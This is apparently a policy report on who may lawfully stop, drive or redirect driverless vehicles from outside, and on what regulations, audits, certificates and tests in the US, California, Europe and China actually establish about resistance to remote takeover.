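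Defenders can use the same models, and they have the source code, which makes flaws easier to find. A robotaxi company also controls all its cars and can update them without waiting for owners to visit a dealer. It should be able to find and fix a flaw faster than Fiat Chrysler did, but a rushed update to the driving software gets fewer test miles before it reaches the whole fleet.

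## Who may lawfully drive, stop or redirect a driverless vehicle from outside?

Some people may lawfully control a driverless vehicle from outside. Company staff act for their employer, and police, firefighters and regulators have legal powers. California requires companies to give outsiders a way to stop their vehicles, so a company that runs driverless cars there cannot truthfully claim that no outsider can stop one.

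### Federal law in the United States

NHTSA regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and the states license drivers. Remote operators fall between the two, and no federal statute sets out who may advise or drive a robotaxi remotely. In July 2026, the Trump administration was still working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

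The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, the main bill on the subject, would require manufacturers to produce a safety case, a documented argument that their vehicles are acceptably safe. They would also need a written policy for detecting and responding to "cyber attacks, unauthorized intrusions, and false vehicle control commands", according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A company could have such a policy without showing that a false command would fail. The bill would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow vehicles without manual controls such as steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

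The bill has not become law. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026, after Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). It was not among the 16 bills that the full committee sent to the House on 21 May (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). The bill's supporters will have to introduce it again when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

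Truck legislation got slightly further with the BUILD America 250 Act, the transport bill that would keep remote truck staff in the United States. According to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, it would also require remote drivers to hold a truck licence and would count time spent monitoring a driverless truck as driving time. Truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, so a company that wanted to staff one monitoring desk around the clock would need at least three people a day. A new committee would recommend how many trucks one person may be responsible for.

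The bill's wording could cause trouble because it covers remote staff including assistants who perform "covered aspects of the dynamic driving task", but under SAE International's definitions an assistant performs no part of that task. It is unclear whether the bill would cover Aurora's specialists, who only respond to queries from a truck. Despite the article's title, the full House never voted on the bill, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend the existing highway law instead.

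### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has gone much further. It adopted new rules in April 2026, and the provisions for emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The rules treat remote drivers and remote assistants differently. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department matched its definitions of the two jobs to SAE's after companies objected to its first versions.

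In California, each remote driver needs a state permit in their own name. The DMV requires three years with a valid licence, no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured anyone, and no conviction for drink or drug driving in the past ten years. The company must describe which tasks its remote drivers may perform and in what circumstances. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence and the company's training and certification for each type of request. If Waymo's tool for creeping out of a fast lane counts as remote driving, Waymo's agents would need the permit to use it in California.

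The rules do not require either group to work in the United States. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the DMV told legislators a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so remote staff may work abroad.

Every remote assistant must be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop "in its current travel path". This is sensible when a car is heading into a fire scene, but it also lets an intruder with access to an assistant's account block a live lane. The rules do not limit how many cars one account may stop.

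Redirecting a taxi is the least regulated of these powers. California's definition of a remote assistant includes someone who gives a vehicle new goals or tasks, so changing a destination requires only an assistant's licence and training. The rules for heavy trucks are stricter. Remote staff may use an alternate route only when safety requires the truck to keep moving, and not for commercial reasons. They can't choose the route using only an ordinary mapping program, which might not show which roads are legal for the truck.

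| Who | What they may make a vehicle do | What the rules require of them |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driver | Steer, brake and accelerate, within tasks the company has described to the DMV | A personal state permit |
| Remote assistant | Follow advice or a new goal; stop in its lane | Any valid driving licence, plus company training |
| Police officer or firefighter at the scene | Stop or move, through remote staff or an override system if the car has one | Official status; the emergency provisions set no method of proving it |
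| Emergency official elsewhere | Leave or avoid an area, along with the rest of the fleet | Official status, again with no set method of proof |
| The DMV | Stay off certain roads, or out of service at certain hours | Grounds set out in the rules; the company can demand a hearing |

Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also impose lesser restrictions, and its November ban on Waymo's freeway driving appears to be one.

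California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to certify that its vehicles meet "appropriate and applicable current industry standards" for resisting cyberattacks, intrusions and false control commands, but it does not name the standards. The company must also describe the cybersecurity evidence in its safety case, and the DMV may consult outside experts. The company does not have to hand over all the evidence because, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, the material may be highly technical and voluminous.

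Companies must send the DMV photographs of the devices their remote staff use, including any steering wheels or joysticks. The DMV can therefore see whether a company has a desk for remote driving, but the photographs do not show which commands the vehicle would accept from other locations.

A company also needs the DMV's approval before it uses a new type of road or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. Replacing the driving software is not on the list of changes that need approval, even though an update could change what every remote person can do. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds out that a company has deployed autonomous functions it did not disclose.

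Tesla's five crashes under remote control all happened in Texas, where none of these requirements apply.

### Orders to keep out

California also lets emergency officials direct a whole fleet. An official can send a company an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area on the map, and the company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid that area. An earlier draft of the rule kept cars out until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. After companies objected that this went beyond the statute, the DMV limited the order to a period that the official sets and may extend.

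The legislature created this power in 2024 after complaints from public safety officials in San Francisco, and the city's blackout in December 2025 showed why the officials wanted it. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times that day to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Companies must now answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds.

A fast response makes it harder to check who is calling. The emergency provisions do not explain how a company should confirm that a message comes from a genuine official. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft, defines such officials to include dispatchers, first responders and police officers, but does not limit the group to them. Software can verify a digital signature within two minutes, but an employee would hardly have time to phone a police station and ask.

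The risk from a false order depends on what it tells the cars to do. A false order to avoid three blocks causes detours and annoys some passengers, so a company can reasonably obey first and investigate afterwards. An order covering an entire city would leave the cars with nowhere to go, and the emergency provisions set no maximum area. A company should also be more suspicious of requests to send cars to a particular place, which the geofencing rules do not require it to accept.

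### Who may write the software

The US Commerce Department addresses outside control of vehicles by restricting their suppliers. Its connected vehicle rule, adopted in January 2025, covers technology from companies that are owned or controlled by China or Russia, or subject to their jurisdiction. From model year 2027, the rule bans the sale of new passenger vehicles that contain these companies' automated driving or communications software. A ban on their communications hardware starts with model year 2030.

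This is the only US measure described here that treats the maker of the software as a possible intruder. It excludes certain makers because no inspection of a finished car could rule out a hostile update later. It effectively keeps driving systems from Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide out of new American robotaxis. It does not restrict what the makers it does not exclude, American or foreign, can do to their own fleets.

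The rule also appears to leave out a company's servers and remote consoles, because it covers software that runs in the vehicle. It applies only to passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so heavy trucks and city buses are exempt, although Ruter found that a Chinese manufacturer could remotely stop a bus it had made. The SELF DRIVE Act would have the Commerce Department review its connected-vehicle rules, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Bill Overview*.

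### Britain, Germany and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A robotaxi would therefore not qualify if remote staff were watching the road, ready to stop it, even if it drove well by itself. For journeys with nobody responsible on board, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle and deal with problems. It leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations, and the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

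The Act does not settle the legal status of driving a car entirely from a distance. The Law Commission found in 2023 that existing law did not clearly forbid it. The Commission recommended a ban on driving from beyond line of sight with nobody in the vehicle, unless the company has special permission. It also recommended a ban on such driving from abroad, where British authorities would struggle to enforce the law.

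Germany regulates remote driving and remote supervision separately. Its remote-driving ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, lets people drive vehicles remotely on public roads in approved areas. The remote driver has the same legal duties as any other driver. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required self-driving vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres.

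The German statute also requires some of the engineering safeguards described earlier. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and if the manoeuvre would endanger somebody, the vehicle must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. It must also enter that condition if the radio link breaks or somebody gains unauthorised access to the link. Jamming the link could therefore stop a fleet, but the statute defines the minimal risk condition as a stop in the safest place possible, so a car that could reach the hard shoulder may not stop in a fast lane.

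China relies more on staffing and local permission. The Ministry of Transport's trial guidelines of December 2023 let fully driverless taxis operate with remote safety staff if the city government agrees and there is at least one staff member for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars in February 2026 would have needed 1,000 people on duty at once instead of 70. That many agents would easily have cleared the San Francisco backlog, but they could not have helped in Wuhan if the cars there did lose contact with the servers. Smith notes that a company has to negotiate with each Chinese city where it wants to run vehicles without a safety driver, so the conditions can differ between cities.

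### Two words in a UN document

Many countries outside the United States base their vehicle approvals on UN regulations, but the working group on the UN regulation for automated driving could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to replace the passage about this disagreement with a clarification that the two terms were never meant to differ. Both would cover cases in which the automated driving system (ADS) needs support for "tactical functions" but still performs the whole driving task.

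That explanation is awkward because, under SAE's definition, tactical functions such as deciding when to change lanes are part of the driving task. A person who supports them is therefore helping with something the ADS supposedly does alone. Such support is consistent with the ADS driving alone if the person only informs the decision and the ADS makes it. But that depends on how independently the ADS evaluates the advice, which is also what Koopman and Waymo disagree about.

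The proposal would also make the terms synonyms, so a regulator could not permit "interaction" while banning "intervention" as a stronger power. It would have to write its own list of what remote staff may do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another proposal would have the guidance cite the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice, which separates remote functions in more detail. Regulators could use it as a starting point for their lists.

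### The Cybercab's joystick

Police and firefighters often need to move a vehicle themselves. An officer can get into most Waymo cars and drive them away, as one did during the Austin shooting. To move Tesla's Cybercab, first responders need the on-screen joystick, which the company unlocks by phone after seeing a badge.

Passengers have already seen the joystick without calling anyone. Within days of the Cybercab's launch in September 2026, two riders posted videos of the control panel on the car's screen, Jalopnik reports. It had a pad for moving and turning, and buttons to stop and to sound the horn. Neither rider could make the car move, so the lock on the controls worked both times. One of them thought the car was in a mode used at charging stations. If so, Tesla's own workers use the same panel, and the police are not the only people who can unlock it.

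If the joystick works only from the touchscreen, an intruder on Tesla's servers might be able to unlock the panel in every Cybercab but would still need somebody sitting in each car to drive it. Someone inside the car needs Tesla's permission. The weak point is the phone call, because a support agent has to judge whether a badge is real during an apparent emergency. Calling back through the police dispatcher would be safer but slower. Tesla could also limit the damage from a wrong decision by capping the speed and making each unlocking expire after a few minutes.

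### Rides that the company stopped

A company can also use its power over a car against the people inside. Shortly before 4 a.m. on 3 September 2026, two minors were riding in a Waymo car in San Francisco when the company detected a weapon-related violation of its terms. Waymo had the car stop and called the emergency services, according to Xataka. Police found a loaded AR-style rifle without a valid serial number and took both passengers into custody.

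About two months earlier, in San Mateo, two 15-year-olds were drinking alcohol in a Waymo car and firing gel pellets from toy guns. Waymo had the car stop in a car park and alerted the police, who detained them. The police told the Associated Press that the passengers had not been locked in and could have left the car.

A human taxi driver might well have done the same. Waymo's terms forbid weapons and require passengers under 18 to travel with an adult, and police in San Francisco recovered a loaded rifle without anyone being hurt. But a taxi driver would have seen the gun, whereas Waymo has not explained whether software or a person raised the alarm in this case. Its cabin cameras record throughout the ride, and staff can watch live in urgent cases.

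False reports would put innocent passengers in front of armed police. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. If software wrongly reported one trip in 100,000, and nobody checked before calling the police, about ten groups of passengers a month would face a stop like the one in San Francisco. Waymo could greatly reduce that number by having an agent look at the video first, though the agent would then be watching people who had done nothing wrong.

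### Smith's case for controls inside the car

Smith thinks emergency crews should have direct control of driverless vehicles, with appropriate safeguards, through ordinary or supplementary manual controls. Smith considers remote staff insufficient because every emergency is different and communication can fail. Firefighters in bulky gloves may be unable to use a phone, and the noise at a fire may drown out a remote agent's voice from the car's speakers. Written guides don't solve the problem either, because NHTSA's collection of emergency guides for electric vehicles already has 636, and nobody has time to find the right one beside a burning car. Smith wants driverless vehicles to be as "recognizable, consistent, predictable, and controllable as possible" for these crews.

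In California, remote staff must be able to stop a driverless car or have it moved for an official. An override system that officials can use themselves is optional, but if a car has one, police and firefighters must be able to use it, and the company must train them.

If every make of robotaxi opened to the same code or key, firefighters would need to learn only one procedure, but a single stolen key would open any of the vehicles. Personal credentials are better, but some will still leak. If 10,000 officials each had a credential and one in 1,000 were misused each year, there would be ten misuses a year, too many for a system that assumes every holder is honest. The controls therefore have to be safe even when a credential is misused. A credential should work only from inside or beside the vehicle and at low speed, and the system should record who used it. Someone misusing it could then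 move one car a short way, whereas a credential accepted over the internet could give them access to the whole fleet.

The industry's main demand is uniform rules. Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said the SELF DRIVE Act offers "clear rules, strong safety standards, and the regulatory certainty needed to scale deployment nationwide", according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). A company operating in 15 cities has good reason to want one set of rules, and different override systems in different states would make controls even less consistent.

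Smith objects that this bill might settle the matter against the firefighters. On Smith's reading, it could stop states from requiring backup physical controls, and could even stop NHTSA from requiring basic ones that would let a responder move a disabled robotaxi. That would rule out a federal standard for emergency controls, which would give the companies uniform rules and the crews a familiar procedure. Smith is also unsure whether the bill's limits on state law would cover the operation of vehicles, so California's rules for remote staff might or might not survive. Smith expects years of litigation over such wording.

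Smith is also wary of official power over people's movement, and defines traffic safety to include the freedom to travel without harassment, "including at the hands of government". Geofencing orders could infringe that freedom. An official could use one to keep robotaxis away from a fire, but could also call a protest an emergency and prevent people there from getting a robotaxi home. California's emergency provisions do not require officials to publish their orders. Publishing a list of orders after each emergency would let courts and journalists see how officials use the power, without delaying the emergency response.

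Information about passengers raises a similar concern. Smith observes that companies can give governments information that officials would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Driverless vehicle companies have said publicly that they do not automatically comply with government requests for this information, but each can change its policy at any time. Smith wants the law to set the same limit for all of them.

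## What do existing certificates and audits establish?

When Senator Markey asked how the seven companies protect the link to their vehicles, Waymo cited an independent audit, Tesla cited a certificate for an international standard, and May Mobility cited an accountants' framework for data security. None of the seven told him it had paid anyone to try to take over a vehicle.

### The audit of Waymo's remote assistance

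In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance and, separately, the way it manages its safety case. The work took several months. For remote assistance, TÜV SÜD reviewed training and working practices, observed operations during a site visit of several days, and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices follow the best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) in 2023.

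In a February 2026 letter to Markey, Waymo added the claims that the audit included cybersecurity and that TÜV SÜD evaluated whether the agents' work counted as assistance or driving. Waymo linked to its own announcement as evidence, but the announcement mentions neither. Waymo could say the audit included cybersecurity whether TÜV SÜD tried to misuse an agent's login or only read the password policy. Outsiders can't tell which it did, because the audit report does not appear to be public.

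The benchmark was a 25-page AVSC document that distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, suggests training, outlines how a request for assistance should proceed, and gives examples of what might trigger one. Its abstract lists no security test. An auditor using this guidance can confirm that agents advise and that the company trains them, but the document apparently sets no standard for keeping intruders out.

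The companies also helped to write it. A slide presentation by Victor (2021) lists Waymo as a co-author of the consortium's definitions of remote assistance, and Aurora told Markey that it "led the charge" to create them. The consortium publishes only what its members unanimously approve, according to SAE Update (2024), so any member could block a requirement that it would fail. The definitions may still be good, and Koopman, who has criticised Waymo's account of its remote staff, called the document "both useful and timely" in AutoVision News. But Waymo passed a test that it had helped to set, and Aurora's claim to conform to the same document is supported only by its own statement.

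A site visit is also a poor way to find out whether a vehicle would accept remote driving, because the auditor mostly sees what agents do during the visit. Outside training, nobody had used Waymo's tool for moving a vehicle slowly onto the shoulder, so an auditor watching live work would not have seen it. Waymo has not disclosed whether TÜV SÜD considered the tool.

Within three months of the announcement, a backlog of requests left Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco, and an agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Neither event contradicts the audit, because well-trained people make mistakes and Waymo does not claim that TÜV SÜD tested how a car responds to a wrong answer or what happens when agents fall behind.

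TÜV SÜD tests vehicles when an assignment requires it. For Vay's remotely driven cars, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, it examined the design, carried out driving tests and wrote an expert report on functional safety and cybersecurity, which Vay needed for approval to use the road. Waymo had no legal duty to undergo its audit, so it could decide what the audit would cover. The same was presumably true of two other TÜV SÜD reviews, one of Waymo's programme for police and fire crews, announced in Waymo (2024), and one of Aurora's safety policies, reported in Fleet News Daily's *Independent Audit Recognizes Aurora's High Commitment to Self-Driving Safety*.

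Future audits of remote staff could use SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, published in August 2026, which covers how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants. It is also meant to increase public trust by standardising how companies describe their programmes. An audit against it might show how well agents are prepared for questions like the one in Austin. It would reveal little about the risk of a thief using an agent's account, because the guidance concerns the training of legitimate staff.

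### A certificate for a process

Tesla told Markey that it designs, builds and maintains its vehicles under a security framework certified to ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. A company that follows the standard works out what an attacker could damage and by what route, rates how severe and how feasible each attack would be, and decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. It records these decisions and keeps looking for new flaws after the vehicles are on the road.

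The standard lets each company decide how to handle a risk. For example, to address the danger that an intruder takes over a remote-driving session, one company might remove the function, while another might decide that hardware login keys make the attack unlikely, cap the speed at 10 mph and accept the remaining risk. Both could earn the certificate. Tesla's own operators can drive its robotaxis remotely, so its certificate cannot mean that nobody outside the vehicle can control it.

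Published documents on the audits of three other firms record no attempt to break into a product. TÜV NORD (2024) certified that Bosch Engineering "operates a cybersecurity management system", for three years with an audit every year. Applus+ IDIADA (2025) certified the Austrian firm TTControl after an on-site audit. Vector Consulting Services' *Cybersecurity Management System (CSMS) Audit* (2025) records that SEG Automotive passed after auditors spent five days on its processes and projects, three in February and two in July. The amount of auditing behind a certificate can vary, and the company chooses and normally pays its certifier.

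Tesla did not tell Markey who certified its framework, when, or for which parts of the business. It does not appear to have published the certificate either, so it is unclear whether the framework covers the servers and the operators' desks as well as the cars.

Such a process is still worth having. A company that tracks known flaws and has to justify leaving them open should repair them faster than Fiat Chrysler repaired its Jeeps, and an auditor can check whether it does.

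### What authorities check under the UN rules

In many countries a carmaker needs type approval, government permission to sell a vehicle type, and the authority examines cybersecurity before granting it. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the authority first examines the maker's system for managing cyber risk and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then reads the maker's risk assessment, design information and test results for the vehicle type, and tests a vehicle. The authority can appoint an outside laboratory, called a technical service, to do this work. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

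The maker has to consider a long list of threats, including staff who abuse their access to the servers, attacks that shut the servers down, theft of the keys that sign updates, tampering with software before the update process begins, and manipulation of functions that operate a vehicle remotely. The list covers most of the routes that researchers have used to attack connected cars. It does not include a maker that deliberately misuses its own updates, or an honest agent who gives a wrong answer.

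The vehicle test is narrower than the list. It is meant to verify that the maker has installed the defences it documented. The examiners test a sample of these, concentrating on the risks that the maker's own assessment rated as high, and they may work with the maker. If a maker had documented 60 defences but failed to install three of them, examiners who tested ten at random would have about a 43% chance of finding at least one omission. Concentrating on the high risks improves the chance of finding the most serious omissions, provided the maker rated the risks correctly. A test of documented defences may also miss a way in that nobody documented.

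The regulation's main advantage over a private audit is that it gives the authority legal powers. The authority must refuse approval if the maker provides too little information or has not assessed the listed threats. After approval, the maker must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work, and must notify the authority of changes that affect the vehicle's security. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the reports are inadequate.

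Authorities must also share each approval and its documents with their counterparts in other countries within 14 days, and those counterparts may object. In a UN working party, several delegations opposed automatic recognition of one another's certificates for management systems, while industry representatives could see uses for it, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The rules fit a carmaker better than a robotaxi service. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain the approval, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance, *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Manufacturers have to show that they manage the risks from suppliers and service providers. If Hyundai applied for approval of a car carrying Motional's driving system, the examiners might therefore learn about Motional's remote desk only through Hyundai's documents.

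UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) applies the same two-part assessment to software updates. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the maker needs records of the software each vehicle type runs and whether a new release affects the type's approval. According to Intecs Solutions (2021), the vehicle itself must protect the delivery of updates, verify that they are genuine and intact, recover if an update fails, and carry a protected software identification number that an inspector can read.

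This should make forged updates harder and unrecorded versions easier to spot. It gives the authority part of what a public log of releases would give everyone. But the maker is the first to judge whether an update affects the approval. Adding remote driving presumably would, so a maker that wanted to hide the function would have to conceal it from the authority, which is a serious but possible step.

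### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can test vehicles afterwards and order recalls. There is no federal vehicle safety standard for cybersecurity, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance either. A robotaxi company can therefore meet the federal standards without showing anyone that its vehicles resist a takeover.

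SecureWorld points out that US carmakers must meet both UN regulations to sell in the European Union. Tesla told Markey that all its vehicles comply with the cybersecurity regulations of the countries where it operates. That statement is stronger evidence in Germany than in Texas, which has no equivalent approval. European approval of a model that Tesla also uses as a robotaxi would be some evidence about the parts the two versions share, but it would not cover remote driving if the European version lacks that function.

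The closest thing to a federal review of remote assistance is the exemption NHTSA granted for Zoox's vehicles. Zoox told Markey that the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and sets requirements for training and reporting. Zoox did not mention any security testing.

### Accountants, bounty hunters and hired attackers

May Mobility wrote that regular reviews of its access rights keep it aligned with standards "including SOC 2". In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company's controls protect its systems and data. The company chooses which systems to include, and usually shows the report only to customers who promise to keep it confidential. Some reports describe the controls on a single date, while others cover whether they worked over several months. A report covering several months could be good evidence that May Mobility closes the accounts of people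 who leave. A claim of alignment with the standard is weaker evidence than a report. An accountant testing access controls also would not normally send a shuttle a false command.

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, do involve people trying to break in. The company sets the rules and rewards, but the outsiders choose where to look and may find flaws in places the company never thought to examine. Tesla paid Jason Hughes and Sam Curry for reports that led it to repair serious problems. If a bounty produces no reports, the product may be sound, or nobody capable may have looked. A lack of reports is even weaker evidence for Waymo, because researchers cannot buy its cars. A company could make a lack of reports more informative by lending vehicles to researchers and publishing how many people examined them and for how long.

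In a hacking contest, experts have a limited time to break into a particular product. The organiser publishes who succeeded and what kind of flaw they used, and gives the details to the maker. A success, such as Synacktiv's against Tesla's onboard computer, proves that a flaw existed. If nobody succeeds, that shows only that those contestants could not break in during the time they had. The published results for 2026 do not include a robotaxi's driving system.

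In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its systems. This comes closest to testing the claim that nobody outside can take control, if the contract covers the vehicle and the control room as well as the office network. The company chooses the testers, the targets and the duration, and rarely publishes the result.

Suppose a fleet has five flaws, each enough to let an intruder in, and a two-week test has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. The testers have an 83% chance of finding at least one flaw, but only about a 0.2% chance of finding all five. On average, they miss 3.5. A company could honestly report that it hired attackers and repaired everything they found, and still have a fleet that others can break into. Repeating the test with a different team helps, as does publishing how the number of serious findings changes over time.

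### The case for secrecy

Nuro gave security and privacy as its main reasons for answering Markey in general terms. Waymo, Tesla and May Mobility mostly argued that disclosure would help competitors, and Waymo also cited a risk to national security. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies keep remote assistance quiet because openness would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

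The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping unrepaired flaws secret, but it is a weak reason to withhold the type of login or basic facts about an audit. Bosch Engineering's published certificate gives the certifier, scope and expiry date, and it is hard to see how an intruder could use them. TÜV SÜD's list of what it examined at Waymo would be similarly harmless to publish if it left out the findings.

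The argument about competitors has some merit, since rivals would like to know how often Waymo's cars request help. But companies have also applied it too broadly. Tesla told NHTSA that publishing its crash accounts would harm it financially, while Waymo and Zoox, which compete for the same passengers, told Markey that they do not ask for theirs to be kept confidential.

Confidential review by a regulator would largely answer both objections. Under Regulation 155, a maker must reveal enough for the authority to carry out its checks, and the authority must keep trade secrets confidential. The maker may keep some of the material on its own premises if inspectors can see it there. Aurora, Tesla and Waymo all offered Markey some form of further discussion with their information protected, so it would be awkward for them to object to such a review in principle. Markey's staff can hear a briefing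 but cannot test a vehicle or order a repair. In March 2026 Markey called the industry "deeply opaque" and asked NHTSA to step in.

Confidential review also has drawbacks. The regulator needs people skilled enough to question the company's engineers, and a store of many makers' risk assessments would be a valuable target for intruders. The public also has to trust examiners whose work it cannot see. Publishing what the examiners tested, on which software version, and how many serious problems remain open would let outside experts notice what the examiners failed to check, without showing attackers where to start.

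### Which question each assurance answers

| Assurance | Question it can answer | Who decides what to examine | What the public sees | Does anyone try to take control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo | Do training and daily work follow the industry's guidance? | Waymo and TÜV SÜD | Waymo's summary | Waymo reports no such attempt |
| AVSC's 2026 training guidance | How should a company train and assess its remote assistants? | The company, unless it hires an auditor | The guidance | No |
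| ISO/SAE 21434 certificate | Does the company have a process for managing security risk? | The company and its certifier | The certificate, if the company publishes it | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | Has the maker considered the listed threats and installed its documented defences? | The authority, guided by the maker's risk assessment | An approval mark | In part, through tests of sampled defences |
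| UN Regulation 156 | Can the maker protect its updates and account for each version? | The authority | An approval mark | At most on the update system |
| US self-certification | Does the maker declare that it meets federal standards? | The maker | A label on the vehicle | No |
| SOC 2 report | Do the company's controls protect its systems and data? | The company and its accountants | Usually nothing | No |
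| Bug bounty | Has anyone who looked reported a flaw? | Outsiders, within the company's rules | What the finder and the company disclose | Yes, if somebody chooses to |
| Hacking contest | Can these experts break this product in the time allowed? | The organiser | Winners and types of flaw | Yes, on the products in the contest |
| Penetration test | Can this team get in with the time and access it has? | The company | Usually nothing | Yes, if the contract includes the vehicles |

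## How could an independent party check that outsiders cannot take control?

A company can earn most of the existing certificates without anyone sending one of its vehicles a hostile message. An examiner who wanted to test a vehicle that way would need a claim that the test could prove wrong. "Nobody can take control" is too vague, because the company can always reply that whatever the examiner did was not control.

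### Three claims that a test can refute

Let s be everything the vehicle's own sensors have recorded so far, and e everything that reaches it from outside by radio, including silence. The onboard program, A, turns s and e into commands A(s, e) for the steering, brakes and motor.

The strongest claim is that outsiders have no influence on the driving, meaning that A(s, e) = A(s, e′) for every s and any two messages e and e′. A vehicle that uses advice cannot satisfy this claim. For example, the robotaxi stopped at a row of cones could receive the answer "the left lane is closed" (e) or "the right lane is closed" (e′) with the same s. The answer is useful only if the car acts differently in the two cases, but then A(s, e) and A(s, e′) differ and the claim is false. A taxi that accepts a destination by radio cannot satisfy it for the same reason.

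The claim is still useful for some of the input. An examiner can divide e into advice, a, and everything that should not affect the driving, m, such as passengers' music and phone connections. The claim then becomes A(s, a, m) = A(s, a, m′), which a robotaxi should satisfy.

A weaker claim is that outsiders have only bounded influence, meaning that A(s, e) always lies in S(s), a set of commands that are safe given what the sensors have recorded. The strength of this claim depends on how S(s) is defined. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin, acting on an agent's wrong answer, satisfied the claim if S(s) contains every command that avoids a collision, but not if those commands must also respect traffic law. The definition must also account for later consequences, because a series of harmless commands can leave a vehicle on a railway crossing with no good option left. Standing still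 is nearly always in S(s), so the claim does not rule out a mass stoppage unless the company also limits how many cars can stop on an outside order in any one minute.

Both claims describe the program A, but an update replaces A with a different program. The remaining claim is that nobody can replace A without meeting stated conditions, such as two signatures from different departments and a day's public notice. Here A must include the settings, maps and neural networks as well as the code. A vehicle that takes advice can satisfy only this claim and bounded influence, so those are the two claims a company with remote assistants can honestly make.

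An examiner should separate s from e carefully. A fake road sign affects the vehicle through its cameras, so it belongs to s and none of the three claims covers it. Satellite positioning signals arrive by radio, so an examiner should count them as part of e, even though engineers usually call the receiver a sensor.

### What each method can settle

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
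|---|---|---|
| Design review | Whether the design includes a function such as remote driving | Whether the cars on the road match the design |
| Tracing data from each radio to the actuators | The routes an outside message could take | What the software at the end of each route does with it |
| Bench test of the gateway | Which kinds of message get through | What every possible content of a permitted message would do |
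| False advice sent to a test vehicle | That the vehicle refuses the messages tried | Whether it would refuse a cleverer one |
| Attack team with inside access | That a flaw exists, or that this team found none in the time | Whether a better team would find one |
| Matching installed software to reviewed source | That the examiner reviewed the right code | Whether the code is any good |
| Hardware-backed reports from each vehicle | Which software the vehicle loaded when it started | Whether an intruder has taken over that software since |
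| Logs and signing records | Who sent or approved what, if the records are complete | What somebody could do but has not yet done |
| Formal verification | That a program meets its specification for every input | Whether the specification and the assumptions are right |

The claims use the words "every" and "always", and only formal verification addresses such universal claims directly. The other methods can refute a claim by finding one counterexample, or make it more believable by finding none.

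### The buses in the mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, carried out the best-known test of a supplier by a fleet operator. In August 2025, according to Newsday, it tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong at Sandvika, near Oslo. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes the site as an isolated environment inside a mountain, where Ruter compared the Yutong with a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Isolation cuts off outside signals, so testers can add one connection at a time and watch what the bus tries to send and what it accepts.

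The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, so Ruter lost interest in it. The Yutong could, and its maker had access to the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter therefore concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese-Made Buses Can be Halted Remotely*, the buses cannot be driven remotely, and Ruter has more than 100 Yutongs.

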